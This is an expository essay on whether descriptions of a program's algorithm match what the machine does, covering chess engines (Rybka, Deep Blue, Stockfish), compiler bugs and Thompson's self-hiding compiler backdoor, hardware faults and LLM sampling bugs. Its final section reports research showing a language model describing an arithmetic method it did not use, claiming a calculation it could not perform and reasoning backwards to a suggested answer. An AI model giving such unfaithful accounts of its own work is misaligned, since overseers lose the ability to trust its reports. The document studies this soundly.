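A reader of the source code can see that the rule for extending singular moves exists but never applies when fewer than 8 plies remain. This disproves the claim that the engine extends every move that is much better than the others, without anyone having to play a game. The engine also searches the alternatives to only half the depth, so it may treat a move as singular when a full search would have found a good alternative.

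The first line also shows that the node counter goes up whenever the routine starts. The test of the other moves uses the same routine, so the total includes positions that the engine visited only for that test. The counter also counts a position twice if the engine visits it twice.

Names and comments are much weaker evidence, because the machine doesn't run them. The selective-depth counter in Vanthoor's engine Rustic was correctly named even while it recorded the wrong line.

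The code doesn't directly show how often the rule fires, which depends on the position, the time limit and the contents of the transposition table. An engine with a hundredth of a second per move might never search deeply enough to use the rule. There is also no general method for working this out by reading the code. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol, and the same holds for whether it will ever reach a given line. For a particular engine, it's usually easier to run the program and count how often the rule fires.

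### The queen that comes out early

Some true descriptions of a program don't correspond to any line of its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually chase that queen around the board. But Dennett reported that nothing in the program, at any level, amounted to "I should get my queen out early".

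Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agreed that such descriptions are useful but wanted to know how they relate to what the program explicitly represents. He worked through several ways in which the early queen moves could come about:

- *A goal built during play.* The code contains a general rule, such as "in circumstance C, make it a goal to deploy the highest-rated piece". C often occurs in the opening, when the highest-rated piece is the queen.
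- *The order of the steps.* The program considers its weakest pieces first and moves on to stronger ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it gets to the queen too soon.
- *The opponents' play.* The program uses poor tactics to fight for the centre. Good opponents attack its knights, and it can protect them only with the queen.
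- *A direct instruction.* The code contains the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen".

Cummins set the first case aside as boring and thought Dennett had something else in mind. That case still matters to a tester, because someone who searched the source for "queen" might find nothing, even though the goal would appear in the machine's memory during a game.

As the designer made it, the remark isn't an algorithmic claim. It predicts moves, and it would be equally accurate in all four cases. It becomes algorithmic if he adds that a particular goal, rule or order of steps produces the moves. Running the program can then separate the possibilities:

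| Proposed cause | What a record of the run should contain | Change that should keep the queen at home |
|---|---|---|
| Goal built during play | The goal, stored before the queen moves | Disable the rule that creates the goal |
| Order of the steps | Moves by weaker pieces that scored too low | Give aggression less weight in the opening |
| Opponents' play | Attacks on the knights before the queen moves | Play opponents who leave the knights alone |
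| Direct instruction | The instruction, carried out before the queen moves | Delete the instruction |

If only changing the opponents works, no step in the program concerns deploying the queen early. Cummins called the description misleading in that case because the goal belongs to the opponents. The weakness is still in the program, just as directions that rely on a neighbour's parked car are faulty even if they usually work. Stockfish's missed mate is similar, since presumably no line of its source code is an instruction to overlook mates in three.

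Cummins also denied that the program would believe the rule in the fourth case. The program represents the position of the pieces and can use it in its calculations, but it merely carries out the instruction about the queen, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. He argued that the program doesn't have the rule as know-how either, since nobody says a rubber band knows how to stretch.

The instruction will normally be in the computer's memory, because the machine needs it to run the program. Under his distinction, finding it there doesn't show that the chess program uses it as information about chess. To show that, a tester would have to find the program drawing conclusions from it or revising it after bad results.

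### From source code to machine instructions

A *compiler* translates C++ source into machine instructions, because a processor can't run C++ directly. An algorithmic claim based on the source therefore holds for the machine only if the translation is faithful.

Source code can prove how the running program behaves only if the code has a definite meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of behaviour that the 1999 C standard leaves undefined, and 52 more for which it allows a choice. For example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined. Some compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true, even though they also gave the most negative integer as the result of that addition. If an engine's scores overflowed like this, two correct compilers could produce programs that play differently from the same source.

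C also lets the compiler choose the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. Suppose an engine uses the function call `max(search(A), search(B))` to get the larger of two scores. The compiled program may search either move first. The first search fills the transposition table that the second one uses, so the node count could depend on the compiler.

Yang and colleagues also looked for outright errors in compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid these gaps, so each has only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code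 for others.

One of the faults was in a version of the compiler GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux:

```
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

The function should return 0 because 1 is not greater than 255, but the compiled version returned 1. That would be correct if the eight bits of 255 were read as a signed number, −1. Alpha-beta search depends on comparing scores with bounds, so a similar fault could make an engine skip a move that its source code requires it to search.

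Ubuntu's modified version of GCC miscompiled this function at every optimisation level, so turning off optimisations, as programmers who distrust a compiler often do, would not have helped. Yang and colleagues found 11 bugs in GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler, that produced wrong code even without optimisation. The standard version of GCC compiled the function correctly, so a tester needs to know exactly which compiler produced the engine.

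These results don't make it likely that a given chess engine is miscompiled. Csmith deliberately generates unusual combinations of language features, and both GCC and LLVM generally improved over the versions in the study. A tester can easily check an engine with the same method, by compiling it with two unrelated compilers and running both versions on one processor core, from the same position and to the same depth. If the scores and node counts match over millions of nodes, a compiler fault in the search is unlikely, because Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program.

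### Proving that a translation is faithful

A *refinement proof* covers every possible run, not only those that have been tested. It shows that each step of the machine either matches a step of the specification or leaves the specification's state unchanged.

For example, the specification describes how an engine tracks a line while extending checks. D is the remaining depth and P is the number of plies played. The value c is 1 if the current move gives check and 0 otherwise. The machine keeps D and P in registers r and p, and takes three instructions to do what the specification does in one step.

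```
specification, one step per move:    D ← D − 1 + c  and  P ← P + 1

machine:    1   r ← r − 1
            2   r ← r + c
            3   p ← p + 1, then return to 1 with the next move
```

The proof needs a map from machine states to specification states, including the states where the machine is halfway through a move. P always equals p. D equals r when instruction 1 comes next, r + 1 when instruction 2 comes next, and r + 1 − c when instruction 3 comes next. With 5 plies remaining after 10 plies of play, a checking move gives:

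| | r | p | D | P | Matching step of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | |
| After instruction 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 10 | None |
| After instruction 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 10 | None |
| After instruction 3 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 11 | One, since 5 − 1 + 1 = 5 |

This checks a single case, but the algebra works for any values. D is r before instruction 1 and (r − 1) + 1 after it, which is the same number. Instruction 2 also leaves D unchanged, because r + 1 equals (r + c) + 1 − c. Before instruction 3, D is r + 1 − c. The specification requires it to become (r + 1 − c) − 1 + c, which equals r, and D is r after the instruction runs.

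If the machine and the specification start in matching states, they therefore match after every move, however long the line is. The proof must also rule out a machine that runs forever without completing a step of the specification. That cannot happen here, because at most two instructions in a row correspond to no step.

If a faulty compiler fetched the next move before instruction 2, c would describe the wrong move. If that move did not give check, r would stay at 4 although the specification requires D to be 5, and the proof would fail at instruction 3. The proof also assumes that r always fits in its register.

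Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler that translates a large subset of C into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. Leroy used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, both to write the compiler and to prove that its translation preserves the meaning of the source code. A property proved of the source code, such as never reading outside an array, then also holds for the compiled code.

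CompCert compiles a program in stages, and the proofs for the individual stages combine into one. Hasp Project's lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers* point out that some stages use a different approach. For example, it is hard to prove that the method for choosing which values to keep in the processor's registers always works, so CompCert checks each choice after making it, and the proof covers the checker.

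The proof depends on formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions. If either description is wrong, the proof can be correct and still not apply to the real language or processor. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of computer science conferences, that her team had to validate its description of C separately. They wrote descriptions in several styles and proved them equivalent.

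Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert. They found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in a part of the compiler that the proof didn't cover. Two further bugs arose because the description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which turns assembly code into binary, caught the oversized numbers. After CompCert's developers extended the proof to more of the compiler, Csmith found no wrong code in about six years of processor time. The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, though they found some in those of every other compiler they tested.

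Even a perfect compiler can change the steps a program takes, because it only has to preserve what the program does as seen from outside, including its output and whether it stops. A claim about the algorithm can therefore be true of the source code but false of the machine code. For example, Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, can replace a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The output is the same, but the machine code no longer adds the numbers one at a time. In Pylyshyn's terms, the source and the machine code are weakly but not strongly equivalent. A compiler probably won't transform alpha-beta search this drastically, but it may well delete a counter that the program never prints.

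### A compiler that hides its own changes

Compiler faults can also be deliberate. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler altered to add a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The password program's source shows no sign of the backdoor, but anybody who reads the compiler's source will notice the alteration.

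But compilers are programs too, and an existing compiler usually compiles the next version. The attacker can add a second alteration that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both alterations into the result. After compiling this version once, he restores the original source. Anyone who then compiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they can't trust, and that the same kind of attack could work through an assembler or the hardware.

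A compiler could add an extra search rule to a chess engine without leaving a trace in any source file. A tester could look for the rule in the compiled program, which is harder to read than source code, or compile the engine with an unrelated compiler and compare how the two versions search. The comparison would miss the rule only if both compilers inserted it. Proving a compiler's source correct doesn't remove the problem, because some other compiler has to turn that source into a working program.

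Thompson's argument shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. When an ordinary engine gives a surprising result, an accidental fault or a misreading of the code is a much more likely explanation.

### Rounding that depends on other users

Sometimes the code looks right but the machine does something else. The description of the algorithm may be wrong because the reader misunderstood the design, or it may be true of the design but false of a particular run. Both happen with language models.

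A language model produces text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them. At temperature 0, the program always chooses the most probable token. Anyone reading that rule would expect the same prompt to produce the same text every time.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

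The differences come from rounding. Computers store most non-whole numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor and got identical results. They concluded that the cause wasn't the one many people had blamed, which was that the processor's parallel parts may finish in a different order each time.

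The cause was that a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the code splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the rounding, which occasionally changes which token ranks highest. When the researchers used code that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, fixing the order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

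In every run, the program took the most probable token, as claimed, given the probabilities the machine had calculated. The claim that the text depends only on the prompt was false even of the design, because the code let the batch size affect the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. A chess engine that runs a large network on a graphics processor could have the same problem when two moves have nearly equal scores. Stockfish's small network uses integers, which avoid this kind of rounding.

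### A sampling step that dropped the best token

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that runs Claude, the company's family of language models. Two of them involve how the program chooses tokens. Normally, the program keeps only enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to reach a combined threshold, such as 0.99, and then draws one of them at random.

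In December 2024 engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0 when it ran on specialised chips called TPUs. They added a workaround and later found the cause. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs 32-bit operations faster. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precision and could disagree.

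Nothing had malfunctioned, since a default compiler option permitted the extra precision. But anyone who read the model's code and concluded that both operations compared the same numbers was wrong about the compiled program that the machine ran.

In late August 2025 the engineers deployed a fix for the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. The program used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. By design, the operation could make mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. But on TPUs, a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and lose the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

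In this case, the description "the program samples from the most probable tokens" matched the design but not the affected runs. Anthropic confirmed the fault for the model Claude Haiku 3.5 and replaced the approximate operation with an exact one.

The fault was hard to find because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before and after and whether debugging tools were on. Adding a line to record a program's steps may therefore make the fault disappear from the run being recorded. Anthropic's ordinary evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so good final answers were poor evidence that each token had been chosen as intended.

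### Processors that miscalculate

The last link is between the machine instructions and the chip that carries them out. Manufacturers test their processors, but not with every combination of instructions and data. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* that some processors at Google gave wrong results without any error message. The faults were usually confined to one *core*, a part of the processor that can run its own program. The team found a few such cores per several thousand machines.

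The blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (DSHR, 2021) quotes an account of how some faulty servers were discovered. A data-processing system began to give wrong answers after engineers made a correct change to a basic piece of software. The change made the servers use some rare instructions more often, and a few machines carried out those instructions incorrectly. Reading the new code more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error.

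One faulty core made a consistent mistake in AES, a standard encryption method. It could decrypt text it had encrypted itself, but decrypting that text on any other core produced gibberish. A test that encrypted and decrypted on the faulty core would have passed, even though the core wasn't carrying out AES.

Facebook engineers traced another case to a single core that sometimes returned 0 when it calculated a power. It correctly gave 142 as the whole-number part of 1.1⁵², but for 1.1⁵³ it gave 0 instead of 156. A program used the result as the size of a file, so it treated some files as empty and never wrote them to the database. The machine logged no errors. The fault seemed random when several tasks ran at once, and became repeatable only when the engineers ran one task at a time. They eventually reduced the code that reproduced it from 430,000 lines to 60.

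In both cases the algorithmic description was true of the design but not of the run. If a faulty processor core returned the wrong depth for a checking move, Stockfish would still be designed to extend checks, but this machine would not have extended that one.

Repeating the calculation on another core usually exposes such a fault. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, a system that does this automatically for selected operations. In tests with deliberately introduced errors, it caught 87% of corrupted results with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four. It slowed the programs by 2–6%. A chess tester can do the same by hand, repeating a single-core search on a second machine. If only one machine gives the strange result, the cause is more likely to be its hardware than the engine's algorithm.

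## Logs, counters and a system's reports about itself

A tester who repeats a search on a second machine usually compares the move, score, depth and node count that the engine prints. These are all outputs of the program under test, whose programmer decided which event increases each counter and may also have altered the total before displaying it. The printed figures are therefore good evidence about a search only for someone who knows how the program produces them, and for several years most users of the chess engine Rybka did not know this.

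### Rybka's node count

Vasik Rajlich released Rybka 1.0 Beta in December 2005. It won a tournament in Paderborn that month, and later versions came first in four World Computer Chess Championships. Rybka's on-screen output showed low search depths and very few nodes per second. Many users concluded that it searched slowly and won by evaluating each position unusually well.

Rajlich did not publish the source code, so nobody could look up what the counters counted. In 2008 Rick Fadden, who had worked on chess programs since 1978, read the machine code and reported on a programmers' forum that neither number meant what users thought.

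According to Fadden, the search consisted of five routines that called themselves and one another, three for the main search and two for quiescence search. Only one of the five contained a counter. Even there, the counter went up only when the routine stored one particular kind of score in the transposition table, which he described as a rare event. Before displaying the total, Rybka multiplied it by 8 and altered its last binary digits. In his reconstruction, `high` starts at 1 and `low` at 1024:

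```
at each event:   low ← low − 1
                 if low = 0:  high ← high + 1  and  low ← 1024

for display:     events = 1024 × high − low
                 nodes  = (8 × events) OR (last four bits of low)
```

The OR works on binary digits and gives a 1 wherever either number has a 1. After 100 events, `low` is 924, so `events` is 1024 − 924 = 100, and 8 times that is 800. In binary, 924 ends in 1100, which is 12, and 800 ends in 0000. The OR therefore adds 12, and Rybka displays 812 nodes. The next few values look stranger:

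| Events | 8 × events | Last four bits of `low` | Displayed "nodes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 1100 | 812 |
| 101 | 808 | 1011 | 811 |
| 102 | 816 | 1010 | 826 |
| 103 | 824 | 1001 | 825 |

Between the first two rows the search continues but the displayed count falls, which a true count of visited positions can never do. Users had little chance of noticing, because engines print the count only now and then. Fadden thought that Rajlich had altered the last digits to hide that every total would otherwise be a multiple of 8. Another forum member suggested that the pattern would help an author recognise copies of his program. We can't tell from the machine code which motive is right.

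Rybka also subtracted 2 from the number of the current round before displaying it as the depth. Programmers can number rounds however they like, but users were comparing this number with the depths of other engines. Setting a depth limit would not have revealed the difference. Fadden explained in *Rybka 1.0 Beta Node Count Patch* that when a user told Rybka to stop at depth 12, the program changed the limit to 14, searched that far and displayed 12.

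Fadden's patch made Rybka print its internal depth and count every call to the routine that plays a move on its internal board, apart from null moves. On his ageing Athlon processor, the patched program visited between 700,000 and 1,200,000 nodes per second. Fadden concluded that, contrary to what people believed, Rybka was a fast program with a fairly simple evaluation, and that it searched roughly two plies deeper than many of its rivals. The speed refutes the claim that Rybka was slow. It is weaker evidence of how much chess knowledge the evaluation contained, although it removes the main reason users had for thinking there was a lot.

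### How others checked the claim

Fadden's analysis was a series of forum posts, and no journal had reviewed it. But other people had already examined the same numbers by different means. One of them used Strelka, a program by Yuri Osipov that many programmers considered a reverse-engineered Rybka. (Rajlich himself called version 2.0 a clone.) The forum member ernest, in *What Strelka tells about Rybka's nodecount and depth*, ran Rybka 1.0 Beta and Strelka 1.8 on the same position. These are some of the rounds, with scores in pawns:

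| Rybka: depth, score | Rybka: nodes | Strelka: depth, score | Strelka: nodes | Ratio of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, +0.26 | 234,277 | 13, +0.26 | 2,058,031 | 8.8 |
| 12, +0.23 | 567,133 | 14, +0.24 | 4,559,434 | 8.0 |
| 13, +0.73 | 1,276,837 | 15, +0.73 | 11,734,770 | 9.2 |
| 15, +0.90 | 2,259,528 | 17, +0.93 | 18,240,777 | 8.1 |

In the third row, both programs switched from a quiet knight move to a bishop sacrifice. The scores and moves match well if Rybka's depth is two lower than Strelka's. In other positions the node ratio ranged from 8 to 25, so a user couldn't have recovered the true count by multiplying Rybka's node count by a constant.

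The comparison shows only that the two displays differ by 2. Strelka's display could have been wrong, or both could have been. A programmer who signed himself Christophe thought Rybka's true depth was its displayed depth plus 3, which would make Strelka's display one too low. He had played Rybka against his own program at fixed depths and cited an analysis of machine code in which Rybka subtracted 3. Another member replied that the analysis was of a later version, Rybka 1.2f, and that in 1.0 Beta the instruction at address 0040D7C9 subtracts 2.

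Fadden's patch is consistent with this. It lists bytes to change, and one entry replaces FE, which is −2 as a signed byte, with 00 two places after that address. The patch also changes two bytes elsewhere from 2 to 0, presumably where Rybka added 2 to a depth limit. Anybody with a copy of the program could check these bytes, which makes the claim about depth much better evidence than most forum posts.

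Some programmers objected that engines count nodes in different ways and that Fadden had no right to impose his own definition. One pointed out that Rybka was counting *cut nodes*, positions where the score reached a bound and the search could skip the remaining moves, and that this count might be more useful to a programmer than to a user. The objection is a fair defence of Rajlich, except that no counting convention explains the altered digits. It also doesn't support the belief that the search was slow, because if "nodes" can mean almost anything, a low node count is no evidence that an engine examines few positions.

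Rajlich may also have chosen this event innocently, because the counter was already in the program. In *Strelka Reverse Engineered from Rybka*, Fadden compared Rybka's machine code with Strelka's source and found that the counter corresponded to a variable called `check_nb`. The name suggests that the program used it to decide when to check the clock or look for new commands, and a countdown from 1024 would suit that job. But the name comes from Strelka, so this is only a guess about Rybka.

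In the same discussion, Fadden matched Rybka's routines with Strelka's one by one, and other programmers asked which matches were evidence of copying. Both programs listed captures by knights first and captures by pawns last. One member thought this order so illogical that it had to be a sign of copying. Another answered that the open-source engine Crafty used the same order, and that his own engine did too because he had followed Crafty. Dann Corbit, a third programmer, proposed counting only unusual features that were missing from Fruit, an older program from which Strelka's author openly took ideas.

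### The dispute over Rybka and Fruit

The same difficulty decided a more serious case. In 2011 Fabien Letouzey and other programmers complained to the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the world championships, that Rybka was derived from Fruit. Letouzey had published the source code of Fruit 2.1 about six months before Rybka 1.0 Beta appeared. The ICGA set up a panel, which had no source code for Rybka and worked from the compiled program. *Rybka Investigation and Summary of Findings for the ICGA* (Lefler, Hyatt and Williamson, 2011) summarises the panel's findings.

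In *A Critical Analysis of the Four Parts of Riis* (2013), Watkins, a mathematician who had compiled much of the evidence, acknowledged that the two programs' searches differed. The dispute was mostly about the evaluation function, in which he distinguished the features a program scores from the weight it gives each one. Rajlich had chosen his own weights, but about 20 features were essentially the same as Fruit's, often in detail. Even a simple feature, such as a bonus for a rook on the seventh rank, can be programmed in different ways. Some engines always give the bonus, while others give it only if the enemy king is on the eighth rank or there are enemy pawns on the seventh.

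Watkins reported that, in about 30 comparisons between pairs of engines, the overlap between Rybka and Fruit was 6 to 8 standard deviations from the norm, with odds of over a million to one against this happening by chance. Those odds depend on treating the scores as random, but analysts assigned the scores by judgement, and programmers all read one another's work. The result still shows that the pair was very unusual.

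Søren Riis, a computer scientist and a moderator of the Rybka forum, defended Rajlich in a series of articles. He argued that programmers who implement the same ideas will write similar code even if they copy nothing. In ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part three)*, he listed differences such as Rybka's "lazy" evaluation, which can stop before scoring every feature. Watkins accepted this one, but replied that several others only made the calculation faster. (In Pylyshyn's terms, Riis was asking for something close to strong equivalence, while Watkins was satisfied with less.)

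Rajlich told the ICGA's president that he had used many ideas from Fruit but that the "Rybka code" in the evidence was "just someone's imagination", as ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)* reports. The code was indeed a reconstruction. Zach Wegner, a panel member, wrote it to calculate the same values as the compiled program and kept it as close to Fruit as he could. Miguel Ballicora reproduced some of the same values without using Fruit's code. Since both versions give the right values, neither can show what source code Rajlich wrote.

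Watkins therefore relied on how few changes Fruit's code needed to generate Rybka's piece-square tables, which give each piece a bonus or penalty for the square it stands on. The Fruit code that generates its own tables has about 50 lines, and one had to alter 4 to 6 of them and 17 or 18 numbers. He challenged people to find an unrelated engine that came as close, and nobody found one.

Comparing moves would have been a poor substitute for reading the code. The chess engines Rybka 1.0 and Fruit 2.1 chose the same move more often than average, but not dramatically more often. By the same kind of test, a later version of Fritz looked like a copy of Rybka, but an analysis of its code appeared to clear it of copying. One theory was that Fritz's developers had legitimately tuned it to match Rybka's moves.

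In June 2011 the ICGA disqualified Rybka from the 2006 to 2010 championships and banned Rajlich for life. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions* (van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues) reports that 16 of the panel's 34 members voted, all for a guilty verdict. One of the paper's co-authors, David Levy, was the ICGA president who announced the ban. The ICGA (2012) described the offence as failing to name Letouzey as an author on the entry forms. Riis thought it most accurate to say that Rybka implemented "concepts and algorithms learned from Fruit". The ICGA's rule concerned authorship, so the panel could find against Rajlich without showing that the two engines ran the same algorithm, and their search algorithms in fact differed.

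### Deep Blue and the missing logs

People trusted the chess program Rybka's display when they should have questioned it. When IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, people outside IBM had no log, and Kasparov tried to work out the machine's procedure from its moves.

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue, described its search procedure in *Deep Blue* (2002). Ordinary processors searched the first plies of each line in software, then passed the resulting positions to 480 specialised chips, which searched a few plies more and then ran a quiescence search. In three minutes, the machine reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies. It searched forcing lines much deeper. Each side collected credit whenever it had only one good move, or only a few, and the program used the credit to extend the search once enough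 had built up, so a single forced reply wasn't enough. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match, while IBM advertised about 200 million.

Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. At move 37 of the second game, he expected Deep Blue to bring its queen forward to b6, which seemed to win material. It played the quiet bishop move Be4 instead. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, quote his view that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". He also suggested that a person might have intervened. Later in the same game, Deep Blue overlooked a way for Kasparov to force a draw, and he didn't believe that a machine capable of finding Be4 could miss something so easy. (He had missed it too, and resigned.)

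That argument assumes that what is hard for a grandmaster is also hard for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who worked on game programs, pointed out that the consequences of Be4 were within Deep Blue's search depth, while the draw was a few plies beyond it. An ordinary search could therefore find those consequences but miss the draw.

Kasparov asked for Deep Blue's logs. IBM refused but later published them on the internet, according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. By then the company had taken the machine out of service, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty and had helped organise the Rybka panel, reproduces the log entry for move 37 in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*

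| Round | Best move and score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6, 53 | 9 |
| 10 | Qb6, 55 | 33 |
| 11 | Qb6 drops to 32, replaced by Be4 with 37 | 182 |
| 12 (unfinished) | Be4, 37 | 199 |

Searching one ply deeper lowered Deep Blue's score for the queen move. Deep Blue then chose Be4, which scored higher by a twentieth of a pawn if the scores are in hundredths of a pawn. Iterative deepening often changes a program's choice of move in this way, and the log contains no separate step for detecting danger.

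Reading the log still requires some assumptions. It labels the rounds 9(6), 10(6) and so on, with no explanation of the 6. Round 11 was 11 plies deep if the first number already includes the chips' share of the search, or 17 if the two numbers should be added. The designers' average of 12.2 plies favours 11. The log also gives no unit of time. If it is seconds, the machine spent a little over three minutes on the move, whereas Schaeffer and Plaat reported roughly fifteen.

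A log published by IBM could not by itself clear IBM of cheating, since anyone able to slip in a human move could also have edited a text file. Hyatt got the same pattern from Crafty on old hardware, which is stronger evidence. In round 23, Crafty's score for Qb6 fell from 1.13 to 0.51, and it switched to Be4 with 0.70. This doesn't prove that nobody intervened in 1997, but it shows that a plain search can produce the move without human help.

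### The random rook move

Another of Deep Blue's moves did not come from its search. In the first game, the machine was losing when it played its rook to d1 on move 44, and its team resigned one move later. According to the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity, Kasparov spent the evening trying to understand the move. With the help of his own chess computer, he decided that it belonged to a long losing sequence and showed how far ahead Deep Blue was searching.

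In Hyatt's thread, another member quoted a simpler explanation from Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*. Deep Blue had chosen to move the rook to f5, but a bug made it play the losing move instead. The same bug, in the code that handled the time control, had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. Hoane fixed it that night. According to Finley, Campbell later told the writer Nate Silver that the machine had been unable to select a move and picked one at random. The two designers differ on whether the machine had chosen a move, but they agree that the move it played did not come from its analysis.

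Like Kasparov, Hyatt saw depth in the mistake. Earlier in the thread, he had considered whether the rook move might have been the best one the machine could find, which would have required an extraordinarily deep search. He called the story of a random move nonsense until someone quoted Hsu. A claim about Deep Blue's search algorithm implies something about a particular move only if we assume that the search chose that move. We can check this assumption directly with a log that records both the best move found and the move sent to the board.

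Later accounts have added to the story. Silver speculated that the bug unnerved Kasparov and helped decide the match, but Kasparov wrote that it was the second game that left a scar. Finley's report illustrates the bug with a grandmaster's praise for a refined move made "while ahead". That can't refer to the buggy move in the first game, because Deep Blue was behind. The praise fits Be4, from the second game, much better.

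### A node count that works as a test

Stockfish's developers use a command called `bench`, which searches a fixed list of about 50 positions, normally to depth 13, and prints the total number of nodes searched. The command uses one thread and a transposition table of a fixed size, and Stockfish's evaluation uses whole numbers, so a given version prints the same total on a slow laptop as on a fast server.

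The total serves as a signature of the search. Developers who change how Stockfish searches or evaluates positions record the new total with the change. If they only tidy the code or make it faster, they write "No functional change", and the total must stay the same. An automatic check compiles the new version and compares the totals. The total depends on millions of choices about whether to search a position, so an accidental change to a pruning rule or a score will usually alter it.

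A different total refutes the claim of no functional change, as long as both runs used the same settings. An equal total supports the claim only weakly. If a patch altered the rule for singular extensions only when 20 or more plies remain, a search to depth 13 would almost certainly never run the altered code. The bench also leaves out much of the program, such as the code that decides how long to think in a real game, which is the kind of code that contained the Deep Blue bug.

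Two different searches can also visit the same number of positions. In the small tree from the first section, an engine that starts with C scores four final positions whether it tries A or B next, so a patch that swapped A and B would leave the count unchanged and pass. Such a coincidence is unlikely over 50 real positions. Errors in other counters, such as the selective depth that Vanthoor corrected in Rustic, also pass because they don't change the number of positions visited.

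The bench doesn't confirm any description of what Stockfish does. If the old version doesn't extend checks, a tidy-up that preserves its behaviour won't extend them either, and the totals will match. The signature shows whether the search has changed, but learning what the search does still requires reading the code. Even Rybka's strange counter would have served as a signature, whatever it counted, because a single-threaded search to a fixed depth would have repeated it exactly and a change to the search would probably have altered it.

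With several threads, the total is no longer repeatable. The threads search the same tree at once and share the transposition table. If one thread stores a useful score before another needs it, the second thread can skip that position. Otherwise, the second thread searches the position itself and stores results that affect later decisions. The order depends on the operating system's scheduling, which differs from run to run. Different totals from two multi-threaded runs are therefore no evidence that the program has changed, and a developer testing such code has to compare averages or results over many games.

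### Language models that describe their own method

A chess engine's log contains only what its programmer decided to record, whereas a language model will answer almost any question about itself, including how it arrived at an answer. However misleading Rybka's node count was, specific code connected it to events in the search. Nobody has built a comparable connection between a model's calculation and its description of that calculation, even though the description looks like a log entry. The model produces the description one token at a time, as it does any other text.

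In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's account of its arithmetic with its internal computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found pathways working in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, and another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together these determine the answer, because 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

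Adding the columns from right to left and carrying is a correct way to add, but the tracing contradicts the claim that the model does this, because the pathways found in the model work differently. The researchers explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its explanations imitate ones people write, while its method of adding developed during training without anyone describing it. The tracing relies on assumptions too, because the researchers worked with a simplified copy of the model, though they then tested their conclusions by intervening on the original.

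Stated reasoning can be accurate, too. In the same study, the model explained its steps in three cases, and each explanation read like ordinary working. In the first, the problem involved the square root of 0.64, and tracing showed that the model did calculate that root. In the second, a similar problem, the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, which it could not do. In the third, the researchers suggested an answer in advance, and the model worked backwards to choose an intermediate value that would lead to it.

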